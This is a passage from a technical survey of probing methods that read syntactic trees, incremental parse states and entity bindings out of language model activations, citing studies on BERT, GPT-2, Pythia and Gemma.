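| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

About half of the links in English connect neighbouring words, so the baseline for comparison is closer to 60% than to 0. Training the networks added 17 to 23 percentage points over the untrained layer. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the untrained layer were mostly chains of adjacent words with simple deviations.

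The researchers acknowledge that a more powerful probe would almost certainly have recovered more links. They chose a weak one to test the narrow claim that a single linear transformation makes distances between vectors match distances in the tree for every pair of words at once. A deep network with the same score might have learned to parse sentences itself.

The method can handle sentences of different lengths because it applies the same B to every pair of words, whether there are 6 pairs in a four-word sentence or 190 in a twenty-word one. It can also distinguish two occurrences of the same word, because each has its own vector. These advantages depend on three assumptions. First, every node of the tree must be a word with a vector. Second, the sentence must be finished, because the method uses a single set of distances and doesn't represent steps. Third, somebody must have decided beforehand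 what the correct tree is.

### Adding direction and labels

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same unlabelled tree, with both nouns attached to the verb. To tell them apart, a probe has to identify the subject.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, did this with one extra matrix. Their probe, DepProbe, keeps the distance matrix B and adds a linear classifier that gives each word one of 37 labels, such as subject, object or root. Each word has only one head, so a link's label can be assigned to the dependent word alone. The word with the highest score for "root" starts the tree. The algorithm then repeatedly attaches the remaining word closest to any word already in the tree, and every link points away from the root.

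On a multilingual version of BERT, across 13 languages, DepProbe got the head right for an average of 67% of words, and both head and label right for 60%. A full parser that also retrained the network scored 91% and 88%. The parser trains 183 million parameters and DepProbe 127,000, so part of the gap must come from what the parser learns for itself. DepProbe's scores were nevertheless closely correlated with the parser's. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues estimated that someone using DepProbe's scores to choose between two training languages for parsing a third would pick the better one 94% of the time.

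Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) introduced the polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Like the structural probe, it treats a short distance as a link, but it also reads the type of link from the direction of the difference vector. They trained one matrix so that links of each type, such as subject or object, point in the same direction, at right angles to the other types. Reversing the vector swaps head and dependent. On held-out links, direction separated the types with a score of 0.95 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.74 in the structural probe's space and 0.80 in the raw activations. The polar probe recovered unlabelled links as well as the structural probe did. It got both link and label right for 70.2% of words in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. The last two are left-to-right models, so their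 lower scores fit with the problem of "pasta", though the models also differ in many other ways.

The two requirements conflict when a word has several dependents of the same type, so a trained polar probe has to compromise between them. In "the tall polite chef", both adjectives attach to "chef" with the same type of link. If links of one type share a direction and every link has length 1, "tall" and "polite" end up at the same point, but they are two links apart in the tree. The structural probe avoids this conflict because it can give each adjective its own axis.

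### Splitting the matrix into a rotation and a scale

Any matrix B is equivalent to a rotation, followed by stretching or shrinking along each axis, followed by another rotation. The last rotation doesn't affect distances, so a distance probe can drop it. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) trains the remaining rotation and scaling separately. Several probes can then share one rotation and differ only in their scaling factors, so we can see which axes each probe uses.

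They probed BERT-large for four structures: the dependency tree, a word's place in a dictionary hierarchy (a dog is an animal), its position in the sentence, and a randomly generated tree. Most of the scaling numbers went to zero. The dependency-distance probe used 189 of 1,024 axes when trained alone. Penalising extra axes cut this to 21 and lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.78. When all the probes shared a rotation, those for dependency trees and those for the dictionary hierarchy had no axes in common. This separation is cleaner than one might expect, since a word's likely place in a sentence depends a good deal on its meaning.

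### Phrases and program code

Linguists also use constituency trees, whose internal nodes are phrases. "The chef cooked pasta" is a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase (NP), "the chef", and a verb phrase (VP), "cooked pasta". The VP has no token of its own, so it has no vector to measure distances from. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) calculated that dependency trees contain only 54% of the word groups in the corresponding constituency trees, while constituency trees contain 97% of the word groups in the dependency trees.

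For each pair of neighbouring words, one linear classifier predicts the smallest phrase that contains both, and another predicts how much deeper or shallower that phrase is than the one for the previous pair. In the example, the smallest phrase containing "the" and "chef" is an NP. For "chef" and "cooked" it is the S, one level up, and for "cooked" and "pasta" it is the VP, one level down. A third classifier handles single-word phrases. Together, the three classifiers' predictions determine the whole tree.

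Relative depth handles unbounded nesting because its labels record steps up and down the tree. A tree twenty levels deep therefore needs no label for "level 20", but the classifier must have been trained on steps of the required size. Adding the word "sauce" adds one more gap and one more set of labels.

On the Penn Treebank, trees reconstructed from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 82.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of labelled phrases. Trees from a network with random weights scored 51.4. BERT scored 80.4 and XLNet, another model from the same period, scored 80.5. Trees from different networks differed much more than trees from two runs of the probe on RoBERTa, so the networks themselves probably make somewhat different syntactic distinctions.

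Programs also have syntax trees, in which a node such as "assignment" or "if-statement" can cover many tokens. *AST-Probe* (López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) adapted the structural probe to these trees. It projects token vectors into a small subspace and rebuilds the program's tree from the distances and labels it reads there. It recovered trees from five models trained on code, with the best results in the middle layers, much as for English. There is less doubt about the correct tree for code, because a parser can compute it from the programming language's grammar. These trees describe the program as written, not what happens when it runs.

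### From grammar to described situations

The same geometry may apply to more than grammar. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of family trees, arrangements of objects, metro maps, ordered variables and people who follow or help each other. A typical description begins "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." They trained a polar probe to recover the network of relations from the vectors of the things described.

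To get around the left-to-right problem, they ended each text with a question listing everything in it ("Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?") and probed the tokens in that list, which the model reads after the whole description. The list has a fixed order, so the probe can't rely on related things tending to appear close together in the text.

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, predicted distances correlated with the true ones at about 0.8, and predicted types at 0.5 to 0.7. With the same probe on a network with random weights, the correlations were near zero. The descriptions were new, so the model couldn't have memorised these situations during training.

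However, scores fell in every domain as descriptions included more things. For metro maps and for people who help or follow each other, adding two things cut the score for relation type by more than half. The probe can handle more items, and each graph size had its own probe, so the drop isn't a failure to extrapolate. The model's own representation may deteriorate or stop being linear, or 30 training graphs may be too few for the larger number of possible arrangements, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. New names for the things described also lowered the scores considerably, while new wordings for the relations lowered them much less.

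Some of the structures don't suit the geometry. No single direction can represent "sibling of" for every pair among three sisters, so the study left that relation out of the directional part of the training. On a metro map, two stations on different lines may be close together but many stops apart.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked it questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y, and either added a relation's learned direction to the correct answer's vector or subtracted it. This shifted the probability of a correct answer, most strongly in the middle layers. That shift is weaker evidence than the edits by McCoy and colleagues, which produced the specific output expected from the changed structure.

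### Memorisation and control tasks

The main worry about any trained probe is that it learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this, the control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label fixed wherever the word appears. "Chef" might always be a 3 and "pasta" always a 1. The network can't have learned these labels in training, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. As Limisiewicz and Mareček recount, Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer predicted random labels about as well as real parts of speech.

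Selectivity can rank two probes on one task, but it is weak evidence of which of two tasks the network represents better. Arps and colleagues' linear probe for whether a word begins, continues, ends or forms a phrase was 95.9% accurate, but its selectivity was only 16.9 points because the same probe was about 79% accurate on random labels. Their probe for the smallest phrase shared by two words was less accurate, at 84.4%, but had a selectivity of 59.9 points. Most of the difference in selectivity comes from the control task, because there are far more pairs of words than words, which makes a random label for every pair much harder to memorise.

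For trees, the natural control is to give each sentence a random tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained probes on such trees and measured how well each probe reproduced them. The correlation with the random distances was 0.22 for their orthogonal probe and 0.24 for the ordinary structural probe. Both probes reached 0.84 on real dependency distances, so memorisation explains little of the structural probe's success. Part of the 0.22 may not be memorisation, because any tree obeys rules that a probe can learn. For example, if A is one link from B and B is one link from C, then A and C are two links apart.

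### Meaning, distance and small changes

A probe might also rely on meaning instead of syntax. Chefs cook and pasta gets cooked, so a reader could guess the tree from the three content words in any order. To separate meaning from syntax, Arps and colleagues replaced up to two thirds of the words in their corpus with others that occur in the same grammatical surroundings. For example, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier". When they replaced two thirds of the words in both training and test sentences, accuracy on shared phrases fell from 84.4% to 73.7%. But the lead over a random network only fell from 26.5 to 25.2 points, which suggests that the probe relies mostly on syntax.

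Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and found a larger drop. Arps and colleagues attribute the difference to training: the invented words were probably not in the networks' training data, so the networks couldn't have learned how they behave grammatically. That seems right, but people can parse "Jabberwocky" from its word endings and function words, whereas the networks seem to depend more on familiar vocabulary.

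Word order affects the probes' accuracy more than meaning does. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested the structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large with 80,000 constructed sentences. The predictability of the words made almost no difference, but when adverbs moved a verb three words away from its subject, the probes' accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes were also less accurate for words deeper in the tree. In ordinary text, for words ten levels down, they did about as well as the raw activations with no probe.

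Even one prepositional phrase could cause the polar probe to make errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural. In 2019, the Stanford NLP Group had shown more encouraging trees for sentences of this kind, with the subject and verb staying close as more nouns came between them. But these were a handful of examples from BERT-large, and the trees contained other errors, such as "the" attached to a verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found the problem milder in BERT.

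The errors might come from the probe. Most links in its training sentences join adjacent words, so it can reduce its training error by favouring neighbours. The model may also encode syntax nonlinearly, or it may represent the wrong tree. Training the probe on a more balanced set of sentences would help to distinguish these explanations. Until then, a wrong tree from a structural probe is poor evidence that the model has parsed the sentence incorrectly.

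La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, replaced a few words per sentence with dictionary synonyms of the same part of speech and recorded the largest drop in probe performance. By this measure, BERT's representations of syntax were as brittle as those of much older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. The test relies on the correct tree staying the same, which keeping the parts of speech doesn't guarantee. For example, replacing "cheese" with "friends" in "cooked pasta with cheese" makes the last two words belong with the cooking instead of the pasta. Using synonyms makes such changes rarer but doesn't rule them out. The result is compatible with the finding that unpredictable words do little harm on average, because it measures the worst case.

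### Whose tree?

Grammarians disagree about what the correct tree is. In "has chased", the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme makes "chased" the root, while a variant, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes "has" the root. The variant gives more weight to small grammatical words and produces taller trees, with an average height of 5.9 against 4.2.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained structural probes for both schemes on BERT and ELMo in 13 languages. The first scheme fitted better in most of them. When the probes used a weighted average of all BERT's layers, its advantage was about 4 percentage points, and in the best layers for Italian and Japanese it exceeded 10. In Basque and Turkish, the second scheme tended to fit better. Full parsers learned both schemes almost equally well (89.9%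 and 89.6% of heads correct), so the second isn't simply harder to learn.

The size of the advantage was related to how much the shapes of the trees differed. A probe based on distances may just do better on flat trees, so the advantage doesn't establish that BERT represents one theory of grammar rather than the other. Trees from both schemes can also be decoded reasonably well from the same vectors. A good score shows that a tree like the researcher's can be recovered, but another tree that nobody tried might fit better.

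### Comparing trees of different sizes

Another approach checks whether sentences with similar trees also have similar vectors, without trying to read any individual tree. Kulmizev and colleagues mention such correlation-based methods as an alternative to probes, and Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) developed one for trees in *Correlating Neural and Symbolic Representations of Language*.

The method needs a similarity score for two trees that may differ in size. A tree kernel supplies one by counting the fragments they share. A fragment is a node with all its children, and it may extend further down through any of those children. The tree for (3 + 4) × 2 has three fragments:

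- the addition with its 3 and 4
- the multiplication with an unexpanded addition and the 2
- the two combined

The larger tree for ((3 + 4) × 2) − 5 has six fragments, including all three of these. Dividing the shared count by the square root of the product of the two totals keeps large trees from looking similar to everything:

3 / √(3 × 6) ≈ 0.71

A tree compared with itself scores 1. The score is 0 for (3 + 4) × 2 and (3 + 2) × 4 because no operator has the same pair of children in both.

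The researcher computes this score for every pair of trees in a collection, computes a second score for every pair of the network's vectors (such as the cosine of the angle between them), and correlates the two lists. With 100 sentences, that makes 4,950 pairs. The basic version doesn't train a probe that could memorise the answers, and it doesn't need a fixed list of tree shapes or positions. Chrupała and Alishahi first tried the approach on arithmetic expressions, whose structure they knew exactly, and then on English.

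The result is one number for the whole collection, so researchers can't use it to tell which part of a tree a vector represents, or which part changed between two steps. A correlation could also come from something that varies with tree shape, such as sentence length or shared words, so researchers have to control for these. The result also depends on how the kernel defines similarity. The score of 0 for (3 + 2) × 4 would become positive if fragments ignored the particular numbers, since both trees multiply a sum by a number.

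## Reading a parse that is still being built or revised

In the unfinished sentence "Yesterday the chef", both "yesterday" and "chef" depend on a verb that hasn't appeared yet. The structural probe still joins all three words into one tree, because a spanning tree can't leave a word unattached. To probe unfinished sentences, researchers need a target that allows separate pieces, such as the stack that left-to-right parsers already use.

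### Stacks and actions

An arc-standard parser keeps the pieces it hasn't yet joined on a stack and can work only on the top two. Each piece is a subtree: a word together with everything attached below it. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, used a version with three actions:

- GEN puts the next word on top of the stack.
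- LEFT-ARC joins the top two subtrees and makes the upper one the head.
- RIGHT-ARC joins the top two subtrees and makes the lower one the head.

The stack starts with a placeholder called ROOT, and the parse ends when only ROOT remains. Here is every step of the parse for "the chef cooked pasta", ignoring the full stop, with each word's dependents in brackets.

| Action | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
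| --- | --- |
| (start) | ROOT |
| GEN | ROOT · the |
| GEN | ROOT · the · chef |
| LEFT-ARC | ROOT · chef(the) |
| GEN | ROOT · chef(the) · cooked |
| LEFT-ARC | ROOT · cooked(chef(the)) |
| GEN | ROOT · cooked(chef(the)) · pasta |
| RIGHT-ARC | ROOT · cooked(chef(the), pasta) |
| RIGHT-ARC | ROOT(cooked(chef(the), pasta)) |

Each word arrives once and attaches once, so n words take 2n actions.

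No action undoes an earlier one. Once RIGHT-ARC has attached "pasta" to "cooked", the parser can't access "pasta" again. If the next word is "sauce", the parser should have left "pasta" on the stack so that LEFT-ARC could attach it to "sauce". A parser can avoid this problem by keeping several candidate stacks and dropping those that become improbable. It then revises a parse by switching to another candidate, without taking a tree apart.

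### Probing for the next action

The most successful probe that Eisape and colleagues tried takes the activation vectors of two words, the heads of the top two subtrees, and passes them through a small multi-layer perceptron:

P(a) ∝ exp(e_a · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + b_a)

Here a is one of the three actions, and e_a and b_a are learned numbers for that action. When "cooked(chef(the))" and "pasta" are on top of the stack, the probe reads only the vectors for "cooked" and "pasta". It always reads two vectors, no matter how many other items are on the stack or how large the top two subtrees are. Eisape and colleagues trained it on action sequences from the Penn Treebank, using vectors from two sizes of GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019.

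An ordinary program carries up to ten candidate stacks from word to word. At each word, it runs the probe on the top of each stack, follows the most probable legal actions until the next GEN, and keeps the ten best results overall.

The network therefore supplies one vector per word, and the program stores the structure. It records which subtrees exist, their order, which words already have heads and which alternative parses are still open. This record can grow, so the method can handle any number of parts. An accurate parse shows that the vectors of two words contain enough information to decide whether to link them when they meet at the top of a stack, but not that GPT-2 itself keeps a stack.

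Eisape and colleagues also argued that comparisons with two other probes suggest GPT-2's own syntax is stack-based. One replaced the perceptron with the structural probe's geometry, so that GEN became more likely as the distance between the two words grew. The other had no stack and attended over the vectors of all the words so far. The stackless probe was the best at predicting individual actions, but its complete parses were less accurate than the perceptron's. Another explanation for this result is that the stack gives the perceptron the right pair of words, while the stackless probe has to learn which words to attend to. In that case, the comparison is more about what makes a good parser than about GPT-2's syntax.

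### Where a finished phrase is stored

A transformer without a stack still has to store completed phrases somewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, looked for them in models trained on artificial languages, where the correct tree is known exactly. Each language comes from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below. Six rounds of replacement turn one starting symbol into a string of 1s, 2s and 3s, typically a few hundred characters long. The models, which were the size of the smallest GPT-2, learned to predict the next character without being given the trees.

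Short stretches of these strings fit several rules, so the standard way to parse them is dynamic programming. The algorithm fills in a table whose entries record whether characters i + 1 to j can form a phrase of type a. It computes the entries for longer phrases from those for shorter ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to identify the phrase that each character belongs to at every level of the tree. They first let the probes combine vectors from the whole string, with weights that depended only on position. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 93% to 100% accurate, depending on the level, for a model with a modern position encoding, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network.

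Allen-Zhu and Li then restricted the probe to a single position, or to that position and its immediate neighbours. At the last character of a phrase, the probe could still identify the phrase accurately. By analogy, the verb phrase "cooked pasta", which has no token of its own, would be readable at or beside "pasta". The models' attention was consistent with this: after they subtracted the effect of distance, positions at the ends of phrases attended most strongly to the ends of adjacent phrases. Dynamic programming needs this connection, because joining a phrase that ends at position i to one that ends at position j requires fetching information from i.

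The probe accuracy alone is weaker evidence for dynamic programming than the attention patterns are, because a variant whose attention ignored the text and averaged over fixed windows did about as well on the whole-string probe.

This kind of storage grows with the text, since each phrase is recorded near its own last token. But several phrases can end at the same token ("pasta" ends a noun phrase, a verb phrase and the sentence), and the probe separates them by level. The grammars had a fixed number of levels, so the experiment didn't test deeper nesting. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the dynamic programming table can also contain entries that fit locally but don't belong to the final tree, but their probes targeted only the correct entries.

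### The order in which layers build a tree

A tree can also take shape from one layer to the next while the sentence stays the same. *Derivational Probing* (2025) measures this by training a structural probe for each layer ℓ on a weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below it. S(ℓ) is the share of links the probe gets right in one part of the tree. The "expected layer" is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer improves the score:

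E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

Suppose the scores in a three-layer network were as follows:

| Part of the tree | Layer 0 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the subject phrase | 40% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Main verb and its direct dependents | 20% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The probe's score on the subject phrase improves by 20 points at layer 1 and 20 at layer 2, so the phrase's expected layer is (20 × 1 + 20 × 2) / 40 = 1.5. For the main verb, it is (20 × 2 + 40 × 3) / 60 ≈ 2.7. This network would build the small subject phrase first.

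In both BERT-base and BERT-large, on single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, links inside subjects, objects and prepositional phrases appeared in lower layers than links between the main verb and its dependents. This order may be exaggerated, because links inside small phrases often join neighbouring words, which are easier for a structural probe. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same probe found both kinds of link at about the same depth in GPT-2.

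The study also links timing to performance. It tested BERT on 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". When the models preferred the wrong version, the main-verb structure had tended to form too early in BERT-base and too late in BERT-large. The researchers infer that there is a best range of layers for this step. That inference needs more data, because BERT-base failed on only 16 pairs and BERT-large on 17, and the timing problem was opposite in the two models.

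This measure can show when a link appears but is poorly suited to showing when one disappears. If layer 8 cancelled a link that layer 4 had written, the probe could still read it from layer 4's share of the mix. The researchers suggest that this mixing is why their scores don't fall in the upper layers, whereas scores in earlier work did.

### Sentences that force a revision

Garden-path sentences offer a better test of deletion and rearrangement. They lead readers to one structure and then turn out to have another. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", the classic example in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026), the horse first seems to be racing. At "fell", the reader has to reinterpret the sentence as being about a horse that somebody raced past the barn. People slow down at such points. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of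 Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) describes one family of theories that attributes the delay to the effort of reanalyzing the sentence.

Eisape and colleagues used sentences like "Even though the band left the party went on". At first "the party" looks like the object of "left" (the object reading), but "went" makes it the subject of a new clause (the subject reading). The structural probe, applied to GPT-2, linked "party" to "left" until "went" arrived. The vector for "went" then fell between those two words, closer to "party" than "left" was, and the spanning tree changed. GPT-2 therefore seems to revise the parse in the way described for "sauce", "cooked" and "pasta", at least in the example they plotted.

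GPT-2's predictions also followed the grammar. The model gave "went on" a lower probability after "the band left the party" than after "the band performed the party", where "performed" can't take an object. The perceptron probe's output differed in the same way at the action that determines whether the parse links the verb and the noun.

To test whether GPT-2 uses what the probe reads, Eisape and colleagues nudged the model's vectors in the direction that made one parse more probable according to the probe:

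h ← h + ε ∇_h P(a | h)

Repeating this in small steps with the perceptron probe made continuations that fit the chosen parse more likely. The largest effect, at layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2, multiplied the probability of the subject-reading continuation by about eight. (The paper also gives this change as 3 nats, which would be a factor of twenty; 3 bits would match.) Most effects were small, and edits based on the other two probes didn't change the predictions as expected. Still, the perceptron probe reads something in the vectors that influences how GPT-2 continues.

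### The features behind each reading

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, objected that the action probe assumes a mechanism language models are unlikely to contain. They used sparse autoencoders to look for the models' own mechanism in the very small Pythia-70m and in Gemma-2-2b. They worked mostly with sentences that begin ambiguously, using two kinds of ambiguity and 24 sentences of each. For each sentence, they also wrote versions in which a different verb allowed only one reading.

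| Ambiguous beginning | Object reading | Subject reading | Verb that forces the object reading | Verb that forces the subject reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the politician signed the bill | He signed the bill | He signed, and the bill did something | rejected | arrived |
| The guitarist knew the song | He knew the song | He knew something about the song | wrote | said |

A comma or full stop as the next token fits the object reading, and "was" fits the subject reading. Both models' next-token predictions favored the object reading for the "signed" sentences and the subject reading for the "knew" sentences.

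Hanna and Mueller then estimated how much each feature contributed to the difference m between the two probabilities. The estimate multiplies the feature's activation a by the average slope of m as the activation goes from 0 to a:

effect ≈ a × average of ∂m/∂a

In Pythia, 65 features passed the threshold for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, and all of them were labelled by hand. Those in the lower layers mostly detected single words. One responded only to "the" and still affected which reading the model preferred, although "the" is equally compatible with both. Many in the upper layers were grammatical, including features for objects, for subjects of embedded clauses, and for places where a subordinate clause could end. In the "signed" example, the clause ends at "bill" on the object reading and at "signed" on the subject reading, so the clause-end feature distinguishes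 the two readings.

When Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the clause-end features from "bill" to "signed", Pythia's preference changed to "was". The opposite kind of edit reversed its preference on the "knew" sentences, while editing the same number of random features had no effect. Both results held on almost 16,000 further sentences. Gemma behaved similarly on the "signed" sentences. On the "knew" sentences, the edit nearly eliminated the probability of "was" but raised that of the full stop only from 0.0005% to 0.4%, so most of the lost probability probably went to other continuations.

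The selected features are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller measured how well these features alone reproduce the full model's preference, where a score of 1 would be a match. The "knew" features scored 0.20 in Pythia and 0.07 in Gemma, and the "signed" features scored 3.48 and 0.23. The score of 3.48 probably means that the selection missed many features that push the preference the other way.

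### Two readings at once

On ambiguous sentences, Pythia activated features for both readings. In its upper three layers, an average of more than half of the features for each reading were active, so it can't simply have activated one reading's features on some sentences and the other's on the rest.

Hanna and Mueller also trained Eisape and colleagues' perceptron probe on Pythia, where it parsed about as well as it had on GPT-2 in every layer but the last. They applied it to the verb and the final noun, without a stack. A link between these two words corresponds to the object reading (RIGHT-ARC as defined above, though Hanna and Mueller label it LEFT-ARC), and GEN corresponds to the subject reading. The probe mostly predicted the link for "signed" sentences and GEN for "knew" sentences, but it gave the other reading moderate probability in all layers except the last.

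The probe result adds less than it seems to. A probe of this form gives every action a nonzero probability. The probe also usually gave some probability to the wrong reading after the verb had ruled it out, and it struggled with sentences like "After the politician arrived the bill", which normally have a comma. The features are better evidence, because editing them changed the output. Hanna and Mueller leave open whether Pythia treats the readings as rivals, of which only one can be correct. *Priors in Time* (2025) applies another feature method, which takes token order into account, to garden-path sentences.

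### Questions after the sentence

People often hold on to a reading that the rest of the sentence rules out. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many answer yes to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", although the sentence means that somebody fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked the models similar questions, two for each sentence. Pythia gave the same answer every time, so it scored 50%. Gemma answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for the "knew" sentences and 70.9% for the "signed" sentences.

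They distinguished two ways a model could reach the right answer. In repair, it would go back to the features that had separated the readings and select among them. In reanalysis, it would ignore those features and build new grammatical ones from the words. Gemma appeared to do neither. The features that mattered for its answers had almost no overlap with those that had mattered for predicting the next word (0% for "knew" sentences and 0.2% for "signed" sentences). Many of the most influential features, such as those that respond to phrases like "Certainly" or "Of course", were unrelated to syntax and just promoted "Yes".

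Removing the earlier features made little difference either. Gemma's accuracy on the "signed" sentences stayed at 70.9% without the ten features that most favoured the subject reading. The largest drop, to 60.4% (five fewer correct answers out of 48), came from removing features found for a different type of sentence.

Gemma's answers therefore rely little on the features that Hanna and Mueller identified. But those features reproduced only 7% and 23% of Gemma's original preference, so the answers may still rely on other features that carry the old reading.

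### Removed or outweighed

A left-to-right transformer can't revise earlier vectors. In "After the politician signed the bill was ...", the word "was" rules out the reading in which "bill" is the object of "signed", but any object feature active at "bill" is still available there. The model can only leave the abandoned subtree out of the vectors it computes next, or stop using the old ones.

In Eisape and colleagues' results, later evidence outweighs the earlier evidence for a parse but doesn't remove it. When "went" changes the spanning tree, the distance between "left" and "party" stays the same. The perceptron probe's output for that pair can't change either, because its only inputs are the two words' vectors. With all three probes, a parse became less probable when the sentence ended in a way that didn't fit it. For the perceptron probe, that drop has to come from later actions, which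 involve the new words. Hanna and Mueller's question-answering results come closer to removal in practice, because the old features seem to go mostly unused, but Hanna and Mueller don't test whether the old reading can still be decoded at later tokens.

A network can remove a phrase from its parse within a single position when the evidence against the phrase comes before the phrase itself. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied small transformers on artificial grammars with both two-part and three-part rules. In these grammars, three neighbouring symbols can look like a three-part phrase when they are the end of one phrase and the whole of the next. The standard algorithm for such grammars, inside-outside, first computes how probable each stretch of text is for every possible phrase type. It then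 works down from the top of the tree, checking how well each candidate fits the rest of the sentence. Parley describes this second pass as cleaning up the spurious phrases.

The trained transformers had a similar division of labour. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, probes could read the highest phrase tested from about the middle layer onwards, while the prediction of the sentence's last symbol kept improving through the second half of the layers. Resolving the ambiguity also seems to take extra layers. Three were enough when every training sentence had the same tree shape, but when the shape varied, Parley couldn't train three-layer networks to make the best possible prediction. The probes tested only for the true phrases and the last symbol, so it is unknown whether the spurious phrases disappear from the vectors or just lose their influence.

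*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) concludes that the old reading persists. To test this, a researcher could train a probe to detect the wrong link between "signed" and "the bill" and apply it at every token after the correction. "After the politician signed, the bill was" would serve as a control, because the comma rules out the object reading from the start. If the probe detected the link more often without the comma, some of the old reading would have survived in the newer vectors. Removing that trace and then asking the model whether the politician signed the bill would show whether the model still relied on the trace.

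## Tracking entities that are introduced, changed and removed

Stories leave outdated information behind in the same way that garden-path sentences do. Here is one in four lines:

1. The peach is in Box 0 and the jar is in Box 1.
2. Put the watch into Box 0.
3. Move the watch in Box 0 to Box 1.
4. Remove the watch from Box 1.

This is a small version of the boxes task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023 to test how well language models follow a changing situation. The full task has seven boxes and up to twelve changes, and the model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) treated questions about untouched boxes as a separate, trivial case, because a model can answer them by copying from the opening description.

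A model could arrive at "jar" by updating a record of every box after each line, or by encoding each line separately and combining the lines only when it reaches the question. Both methods give the same answer, but a probe at the end of each line should recover the current contents of every box only if the model uses the first.

| After reading | If the model updates a stored state | If it works out the answer when asked |
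| --- | --- | --- |
| Line 1 | Peach in Box 0, jar in Box 1 | Peach paired with Box 0, jar paired with Box 1 |
| Line 2 | Peach and watch in Box 0, jar in Box 1 | Watch put into Box 0 |
| Line 3 | Peach in Box 0, jar and watch in Box 1 | Watch moved from Box 0 to Box 1 |
| Line 4 | Peach in Box 0, jar in Box 1, watch in no box | Watch removed from Box 1 |
| "Box 1 contains the" | Same as after line 4 | Jar in Box 1, but no location for the peach |

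The vectors from line 2 can't help decide between these accounts, because in a left-to-right model they pair the watch with Box 0 whatever happens later.

Early work avoided this problem by probing models whose encoders, like BERT, attend to the whole text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) probed BART and T5 on texts that list the contents of several beakers and then describe changes to them. The probe averages the vectors of the words that describe a beaker's initial contents and uses the average to predict the beaker's final contents. This can work because those vectors can contain information about the later changes.

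### Binding IDs

Under either account, the model must connect the jar with Box 1 and not Box 0. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this problem mostly in LLaMA-30B, using facts that don't change. They typically gave the model a text stating that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in.

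They proposed that the model assigns each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and adds a vector for that label to both members of the pair:

entity vector = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute vector = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the entity (Alice), a is the attribute (France) and k is the number of the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute with the same ID as Bob. Unlike tensor product binding, this scheme needs only addition, because the entity and its attribute are at different tokens.

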